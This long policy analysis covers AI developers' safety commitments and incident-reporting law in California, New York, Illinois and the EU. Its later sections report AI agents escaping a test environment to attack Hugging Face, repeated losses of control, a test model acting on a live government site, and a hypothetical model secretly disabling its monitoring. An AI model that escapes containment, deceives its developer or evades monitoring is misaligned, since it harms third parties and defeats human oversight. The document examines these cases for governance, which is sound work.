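The next premise, about what the world loses if a careful company drops out, probably matters most. RogerDearnaley illustrated it with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose a company thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if the company itself moves quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company in the race does. Then stopping alone looks like a bad choice.

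However, staying in the race does not guarantee winning it. If the careful company has a one in three chance of winning, staying in gives a 67% chance of a good outcome, only seven percentage points better than dropping out. If its presence makes the other companies hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by seven points whoever wins, the gain disappears. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint without giving numbers, arguing that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which Mowshowitz considers woefully inadequate.

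Anthropic replies that its example improves the whole industry. Part of the evidence in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) comes from hiring. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can still have some influence when it is not in the lead. The second concession weakens the case against pausing, because a company that fell a few months behind would keep some of its influence.

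Even if every premise is true, the argument does not explain why Anthropic dropped the notice clause. A company that paused for two years could lose its position, but telling an agency about a model takes little more than some staff time and carries some risk of a leak. If companies cannot coordinate, a government that might coordinate them needs the information more. Anthropic could reply that Risk Reports and new legal duties made a separate notice redundant. That would be reasonable for information the company publishes in full, but not for what it redacts.

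Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". But he pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He thought readers had too easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably.

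Footnote 17 partly supports this. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards, but only if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. In version 3.0 it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it removed the unconditional commitment before its own exception applied. Doing this early and openly has some merit, because a company that expects to break a promise under pressure should warn people who rely on it. The change also shows that a government could never safely have planned around a voluntary pause. It may matter beyond Anthropic too, because frameworks like this one have, according to GovAI, served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

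Critics have treated the change as a broken promise. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement by leading figures condemning Anthropic, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported that month in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The criticism identifies a real weakness in the collective-action argument, though it does not rebut it. Anthropic judges for itself whether its rivals leave it no choice, and it benefits commercially if it decides they do.

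If no company can safely stop alone, regulation matters more, and a company that relies on this argument ought to lobby harder for it. Anthropic has done a fair amount to support regulation. Its October 2026 roadmap included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In the November essay, Amodei proposed federal legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

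The policies a company lobbies for matter as much as how hard it lobbies. Earlier in the fall, someone leaked a draft federal bill by Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, Amodei instead argues that federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic could list both in a Risk Report as efforts to encourage regulation, although the two approaches might leave officials with very different powers.

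### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei adds that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

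This delay looks a lot like what Anthropic promised in 2023, since training waited because the safeguards were not good enough. The delay was voluntary and unilateral. The collective-action argument therefore shows only that a careful company cannot stop alone for long. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Developer A, with a lead of six months, could delay about four times for that long before its rivals caught up, and would still need another eighteen months to finish its security work.

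The six-week delay probably did little to slow AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues while the big training run is on hold.

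The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They say the effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the delayed one.

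These forecasts estimate how much later the danger arrives, but Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve its safeguards. Its security engineers got six more weeks before they had new weights to protect, which could be worthwhile even if the rest of the field barely slowed. The forecasts also weaken the company's own argument, because if holding back a large training run for six weeks delays progress by only a few days, a careful developer may lose less by pausing than Anthropic fears. It could still lose customers, which the forecasts do not measure.

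Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the public statement were a cover for racing ahead. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic may be able to check. Version 3.4 gives no government agency similar access, so officials would have to rely on the evaluators, whistleblowers or whatever information the law lets them demand.

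Amodei now wants a government to have much more power than any version of Anthropic's policy has offered it. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that the government should be able to block a frontier model's training, internal use and release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The decision would then be the government's, and it would bind Developers B and C if the government had authority over them. Lifland supports this power but doubts that a slowdown in one country would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China.

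## What California's SB 53 requires developers to report

Anthropic could drop its voluntary promise to notify the US government, but developers must comply with California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. Developers must report certain incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The largest developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

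When a model crosses a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, that alone is not an incident under the act. If the developer has not released the model, the state will mainly learn about the crossing from one of the summaries, which may arrive months later.

### Which developers the act covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the law, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

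Only a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to publish a safety framework and send Cal OES summaries about internal use. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the act's penalties apply only to the large ones. A start-up with billions in investment and almost no revenue could therefore train a model as capable as Developer A's and use it internally without telling Cal OES. If the model then caused an incident, the start-up would have to report it, but would face no penalty under the act for failing to do so.

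Computing power is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better algorithms let a company train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the model falls outside the definition. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change which developers it covered by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers. The Legislature removed that power to meet opponents' concerns.

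### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the act's duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

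- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The human oversight condition leaves out a lot of misuse. Suppose a foreign intelligence service stole Developer A's model and its officers directed the model step by step in an attack on a power grid. Those officers would arguably be providing meaningful oversight, so the attack could fall outside the definition even if it killed hundreds of people.

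The definition doesn't mention automated AI research either, the ability that put Developer A's model over its threshold. For the definition to apply, Developer A would have to foresee that the model might help with a weapon, attack someone by itself or escape control. A company that lets a model do most of the work on its successor could reasonably foresee a loss of control. But a company that wanted to avoid the definition could argue that this danger is too indirect to foresee, much as it could under Google's notice clause.

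The act is stricter than the companies' own frameworks on one point. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model. A company can therefore cite a chemistry textbook to show that a risk falls outside the definition, but not a rival's chatbot. This rules out part of the argument that a model adds little risk when rival models can already do the same things, though a company could still argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to an attack that a rival's model would have made possible anyway.

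### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer has to file an incident report only for a "critical safety incident". The act recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes to or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
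- deception by a model against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it has several conditions. A model that openly ignores an instruction does not qualify, nor does one that hides its actions from an outside company but not from its developer. The developer can also exclude trivial deception by concluding that it did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

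The category for stolen weights has the biggest gap. If a state's hackers copied Developer A's model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this category until it led to a death or an injury. By then the hackers might have had the model for years. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk probably covers only harm on the scale given in the definition, so extortion of $300 million from a chain of hotels by an AI agent would not count.

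The Legislature narrowed these categories deliberately. According to the committee's analysis, late changes to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This limit is reasonable in some cases, because an injury is easier to establish than a danger, and a broad definition could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. The argument for it is much weaker for stolen weights, because theft of a frontier model should be rare and serious, and officials can do the most about it before anyone uses the model.

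### Where each report goes

| Report | Who must provide it | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Any frontier developer | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Any frontier developer | A suitable authority, such as a police or public safety agency | Within 24 hours of discovery |
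| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Cal OES, confidentially | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report | Any frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | The public | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |

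An incident report can be short. The state code's section on incidents, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report when it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES only has to review developers' reports.

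The 24-hour deadline applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk to life. It does not cover a company that merely realizes its new model could help someone make a biological weapon next week, because the company has not discovered an incident.

The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The act does not prescribe specific thresholds or safeguards. A company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it safely can. It must keep the unredacted text for five years but does not have to send it to the state.

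### How the state would hear about a threshold crossing

In July 2025, amendments to SB 53 would have required developers to disclose when their models exceeded capability thresholds and to document their response, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text does not expressly require either.

For models that a large developer releases, the difference may be small. The transparency report has to summarize the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, so a careful reader could often tell that a model had crossed a threshold. But a company that hasn't resolved a threshold crossing has good reason not to release the model, and using it internally does not count as deploying it. If the model is only used internally, the state depends on the confidential summaries.

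Developers have a lot of control over what these summaries contain and when they arrive. The default interval is three months, but a developer can set another "reasonable schedule" by telling Cal OES in writing, and the act does not require the office to approve it. The act also does not specify how long or detailed a summary must be. Developers must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but their own frameworks largely determine when they conduct one.

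The duty to send summaries has another gap, because it covers only catastrophic risks that result from "internal use." The act's definition of catastrophic risk also includes risks from storing a model, which would cover the danger that someone steals the weights. If Developer A stopped using its model but left the weights on poorly protected servers, it could argue that it had nothing to summarize. It would be odd if pausing work, which is otherwise the cautious choice, removed the duty to report.

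Still, a company takes a legal risk if it sends a summary that hides the problem. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Developer A described its security as adequate while its engineers were reporting a two-year gap, the attorney general would have grounds to sue.

OpenAI's finding in August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber capability was not in itself a critical safety incident under SB 53. OpenAI chose to publish the finding, but the law would have allowed the company to wait and report it in the next scheduled summary, which the public would not have seen.

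### Reports from employees

An employee can report a threshold crossing that the company does not have to report. SB 53 protects certain staff who disclose a violation of the act, or information that they reasonably believe shows a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies have no duty to report such a danger to Cal OES.

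These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include Cal OES, which receives nearly all the other confidential reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with their directors and officers every quarter.

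The protections are fairly strong for the employees they cover. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Courts can issue an injunction while the case continues and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

Critics mainly object that SB 53's whistleblower protections cover too few people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The Legislature removed contractors, for example. LawAI adds that firms hired to evaluate models are not protected from retaliation for making reports or helping with government investigations. These omissions matter because outside testers may be the first to find that a model is more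 dangerous than its developer thinks.

An engineer who works on computing infrastructure and hears about the problem over lunch probably does not qualify either. That engineer can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53. But crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards might not break any law, so the general law might not help.

### What California can do with the information

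Cal OES must review the incident reports developers submit. Cal OES or the attorney general may then send those reports, and reports from employees, to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

This provision does not mention the summaries about internal use. Cal OES must limit access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Another law might authorize it to warn a federal agency about their contents, but SB 53 does not clearly do so. The access limit protects sensitive information from leaking, which is a serious concern when a summary may describe a valuable and poorly guarded model. Unfortunately, it also makes the act's main source of information on unresolved crossings the hardest to share with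 officials who might be able to help.

Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Neither yearly report has to include anything from the internal-use summaries, and the public cannot request the original reports under the state's public records law. Cal OES could tell lawmakers that it had reviewed no incidents in a year when several companies had crossed thresholds without adequate safeguards.

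The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident, omits a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. A $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large. Bad publicity from a lawsuit may hurt a developer more than the penalties.

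SB 53 penalizes companies that break their own frameworks, which gives some voluntary promises legal force. If a company's framework says it will halt training when safeguards fall short, the attorney general can act if the company keeps training. A promise that the company "aims" to inform a government is much harder to enforce. The rule may encourage companies to write weaker promises, although a company that removes a firm promise has to publish its reasons within 30 days.

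California could also hand incident reporting over to the federal government. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's, and developers can then follow that instead. The federal rules need not require developers to report to California. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for this (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). If the process produces a suitable written standard, Cal OES could designate it and stop receiving incident reports from developers that follow it. Developers would still have to send summaries on internal use, because a different section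 of the act requires them.

### Developer A under SB 53

Suppose Developer A is a large frontier developer and sends its summaries at the end of each quarter. On March 1, 2027, its staff conclude that its new model can do their work. Developer A's security will not be adequate until March 2029. Developers B and C will reach the same threshold around September 1, 2027.

Developer A doesn't have to report anything within 15 days of March 1, because nobody has suffered harm and the model has not deceived the company. The staff finish assessing the risks of internal use on April 12, too late for the March summary, so Developer A includes the results in its June 30 summary. Cal OES learns about the model four months after the crossing and two months before the rivals have one like it. If Developer A had set a six-month schedule, with summaries at the end of March and September, Cal OES would find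 out after all three companies had such a model.

In the meantime, a safety tester at the company could tell the attorney general on March 2. This is the fastest route, but it depends on someone being willing to risk their career and sure enough that the danger is "specific and substantial".

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights on May 10 and Developer A notices on May 20. If nobody has been injured, SB 53 does not require an incident report. On November 3 the service uses the stolen model in an attack that kills several people, and on November 8 Developer A learns that its model was involved. It then has until November 23 to report the theft to Cal OES, more than six months after the weights were copied. If it also discovers on November 8 that another deadly attack is imminent, it has to tell an appropriate authority by the next day.

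A different incident could lead to an earlier report. If the model secretly switches off its monitoring on July 1 and staff discover this on July 6, Developer A must report it by July 21, provided the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The short statement in the report would describe that episode but would not have to mention the security gap.

If Developers B and C are also large frontier developers, they have to send summaries to Cal OES too. By the end of 2027, the office could have evidence that three companies have models capable of automating AI research and that none of them can protect the weights, which none of the companies would know for certain. SB 53 does not give the office authority to order any of them to stop.

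### How companies turn the law into procedure

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the act took effect. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These categories closely match the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The framework also describes how Anthropic grades models' capabilities, protects their weights and responds to safety incidents.

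Anthropic kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance framework. If only the compliance framework counts as the company's "frontier AI framework" under SB 53, breaking a promise in the voluntary policy would probably not be punishable as a breach of that framework. The attorney general might still be able to act if Anthropic had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework.

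A company has to decide whether an event meets the act's definition of an incident and when it discovered the event. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its models closely may have to report within about two weeks of an incident, while one that hardly monitors them could take months and still meet the deadline. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents but sets no minimum standard for monitoring.

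In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have violated SB 53. According to the group, OpenAI had committed in its framework to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A watchdog can make this kind of complaint only about documents that are supposed to be public, because it cannot tell whether a company has left something out of a confidential summary.

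### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the Attorney General of California later filed against OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

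State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Their view is understandable, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack counts as a realized catastrophic risk only if the harm is enormous. Deception was the most plausible category, since the agents had escaped OpenAI's containment. But an agent can find and use a hole in a testing environment without deceiving anyone.

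OpenAI had no duty to tell Cal OES about the attack, though Hugging Face could have reported it through the channel for reports from the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought it had been a mistake to pass a law that did not cover the attack. He had proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. None of these would count as a loss-of-control incident under SB 53 unless someone was injured.

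California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned about the incidents through an investigation that began in September. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Bonta had also subpoenaed OpenAI by October 2. He sued on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the state accused OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details about "the full universe of incidents". The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state can therefore pursue a company over events that SB 53 does not require the company to report, but in this case the state had to begin after the attack and argue over documents.

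Companies sometimes volunteer more than the law requires. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Hoefer reports that nobody processed the applications and that Anthropic itself told the government about them. The episode was probably too minor for SB 53 to require a report, though a report would have helped officials judge how well companies contain their agents.

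### Proposals to widen the act

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, a month after the attack. It had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its suggestions included requiring developers to monitor the most capable models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). It also suggested stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

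Mandatory monitoring would stop careless companies from discovering incidents late, but it would do less to change which incidents they must report. OpenAI could have detected the Hugging Face attack within minutes and still not have been required to report it to Cal OES.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from September, addresses that gap more directly. It recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) criticized state laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence companies must keep. GovAI also suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, which might help because a company that fears a lawsuit has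 a reason to report as little as possible.

These changes would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. They would not necessarily cover Developer A, because even a near miss is an event, and a model that works as intended on a server but is too easy to steal has not nearly caused an accident. To learn about such a model promptly, the state would need to require developers to report the crossing itself, as lawmakers considered doing in July 2025.

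On November 10, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which gives advice on putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* defends the act's basic approach, which trusts companies to design their own safety practices and has public bodies verify what they say. It argues that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, while acting too late could leave society exposed. Reports give lawmakers evidence to help them decide when to act. The paper recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and it identifies how to sort that information as an important early decision. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The paper's argument for starting with evidence is reasonable, but it depends on the evidence reaching people who can use it, and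 the act restricts its reports on internal models to a very small group.

California is now considering measures that go well beyond better reporting. On September 18, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), citing, among other things, AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including the idea of a "kill switch". It also convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

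The state released the resulting recommendations on November 18. They would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

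Independent testing during training would probably do the most to reveal Developer A's problem. An outside tester could find that the model had crossed a threshold and that its security was inadequate before the company decided what to put in a summary. Whether officials learned of this promptly would depend on what the testers were required to report and to whom.

None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until the Legislature acts, a developer in California with a dangerous model and inadequate safeguards can comply with SB 53 by describing the risks of internal use in its next confidential summary.

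## Reporting duties in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed laws much like SB 53, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A law can require a report when a model passes a certain size, when its developer assesses the risks, or when something goes wrong. The two states use size only to decide which developers to cover, while the EU also requires developers to notify officials when a model passes a size threshold, which can happen before training has finished. None of these laws requires a developer to tell officials promptly that a model has crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

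The table's New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a 2026 amendment that replaced the original law. The Illinois entries come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. After the governor signed the bill, its sponsor gave the same deadline and recipients for incident reports in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

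| Law and trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York: critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
| New York: assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | Same office | Same | January 1, 2027 |
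| Illinois: critical safety incident | 72 hours | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general | Same as New York | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois: assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another schedule the agency agrees to | Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Same as New York | January 1, 2027 |
| EU: training passes 10^25 operations | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
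| EU: serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office | Same | Same |

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California. They also set the same 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk to life. As in California, the penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### How New York differs from California

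New York's Legislature originally passed a stricter rule in 2025, which would have required developers to report stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it brought some key definitions into line with California's but kept New York's much shorter deadline. Developers now have to report the theft of a model only if it leads to a death or an injury.

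The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer therefore can't put off the deadline by keeping its investigation open after the evidence is clear.

New York also makes better use of the confidential summaries about internal models. A California developer can choose any reasonable schedule for submitting them, but in New York the office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, while California's SB 53 does not clearly allow Cal OES to share them. If Developer A's summary showed that a government's hackers could steal its model, New York could tell a federal security agency.

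The office may also consider additional reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The statute's examples include providing information after an incident and transmitting safety frameworks. New York might be able to use this power to require notice of a threshold crossing without passing another law, although a company could argue in court that such a rule went beyond what the Legislature intended.

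The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which leaves a gap for some unreleased models. A popular chatbot qualifies. But if Developer A trained its model in Texas and let only its California staff use it, the company could argue that New York had no right to a summary. That argument would be much weaker if researchers in a New York office used the model every day.

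A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three people officials can contact, for example if they hear a rumor about Developer A. It doesn't describe what any model can do.

### Audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three states' laws as apparently coordinated, with Illinois adding the country's first requirement for independent safety audits of AI labs.

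Every year, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes under the act. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations. If Developer A's framework required it to stop using a model it could not protect, and it continued anyway, a competent auditor would have a good chance of finding out.

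Officials would still find out late. The framework and audit duties begin only on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). After receiving the auditor's report, the company has 30 days to publish it and send it to the state. It can redact details that would endanger its cybersecurity, which might well include a two-year gap in security. An audit also tests compliance rather than danger, so a company could pass even if its framework lets it accept a large risk.

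Employees may be a faster source of information. Illinois protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's emergency agency. The agency also receives the companies' summaries, so it could compare an employee's account with the company's. California's whistleblower protections don't list Cal OES, its emergency agency, as a recipient of protected reports, and New York's act has no whistleblower section.

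### Notifying the EU about a large model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By 2026 Anthropic was training some of its leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models can be well within the scope of the EU law even if none of the three state laws covers them.

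Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the criterion, or after the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts. The developer must provide the information showing that the model meets the criterion. It can also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this.

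A company can't easily spend months debating whether a model has met a trigger based on size, as Developer A's staff might debate whether a model really does their work. But size is a poor guide to any particular danger. The Commission would receive much the same notice for a model that automates AI research as for one that is merely large, and the company would not have to mention that its security was inadequate.

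### Serious incidents in Europe

Article 55 requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's published template for these reports makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The difficulty is the definition of a serious incident, which must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* observes that lawmakers seem to have defined an incident as harm that has already occurred, although the rest of the act focuses on possible harm. Lawmakers also wrote the definition for finished AI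 products and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this definition badly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that only harm to property could plausibly apply, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which the attack did not damage. However, the Commission's guidelines also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, such as cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of a secure environment. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission alone enforces these rules and says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

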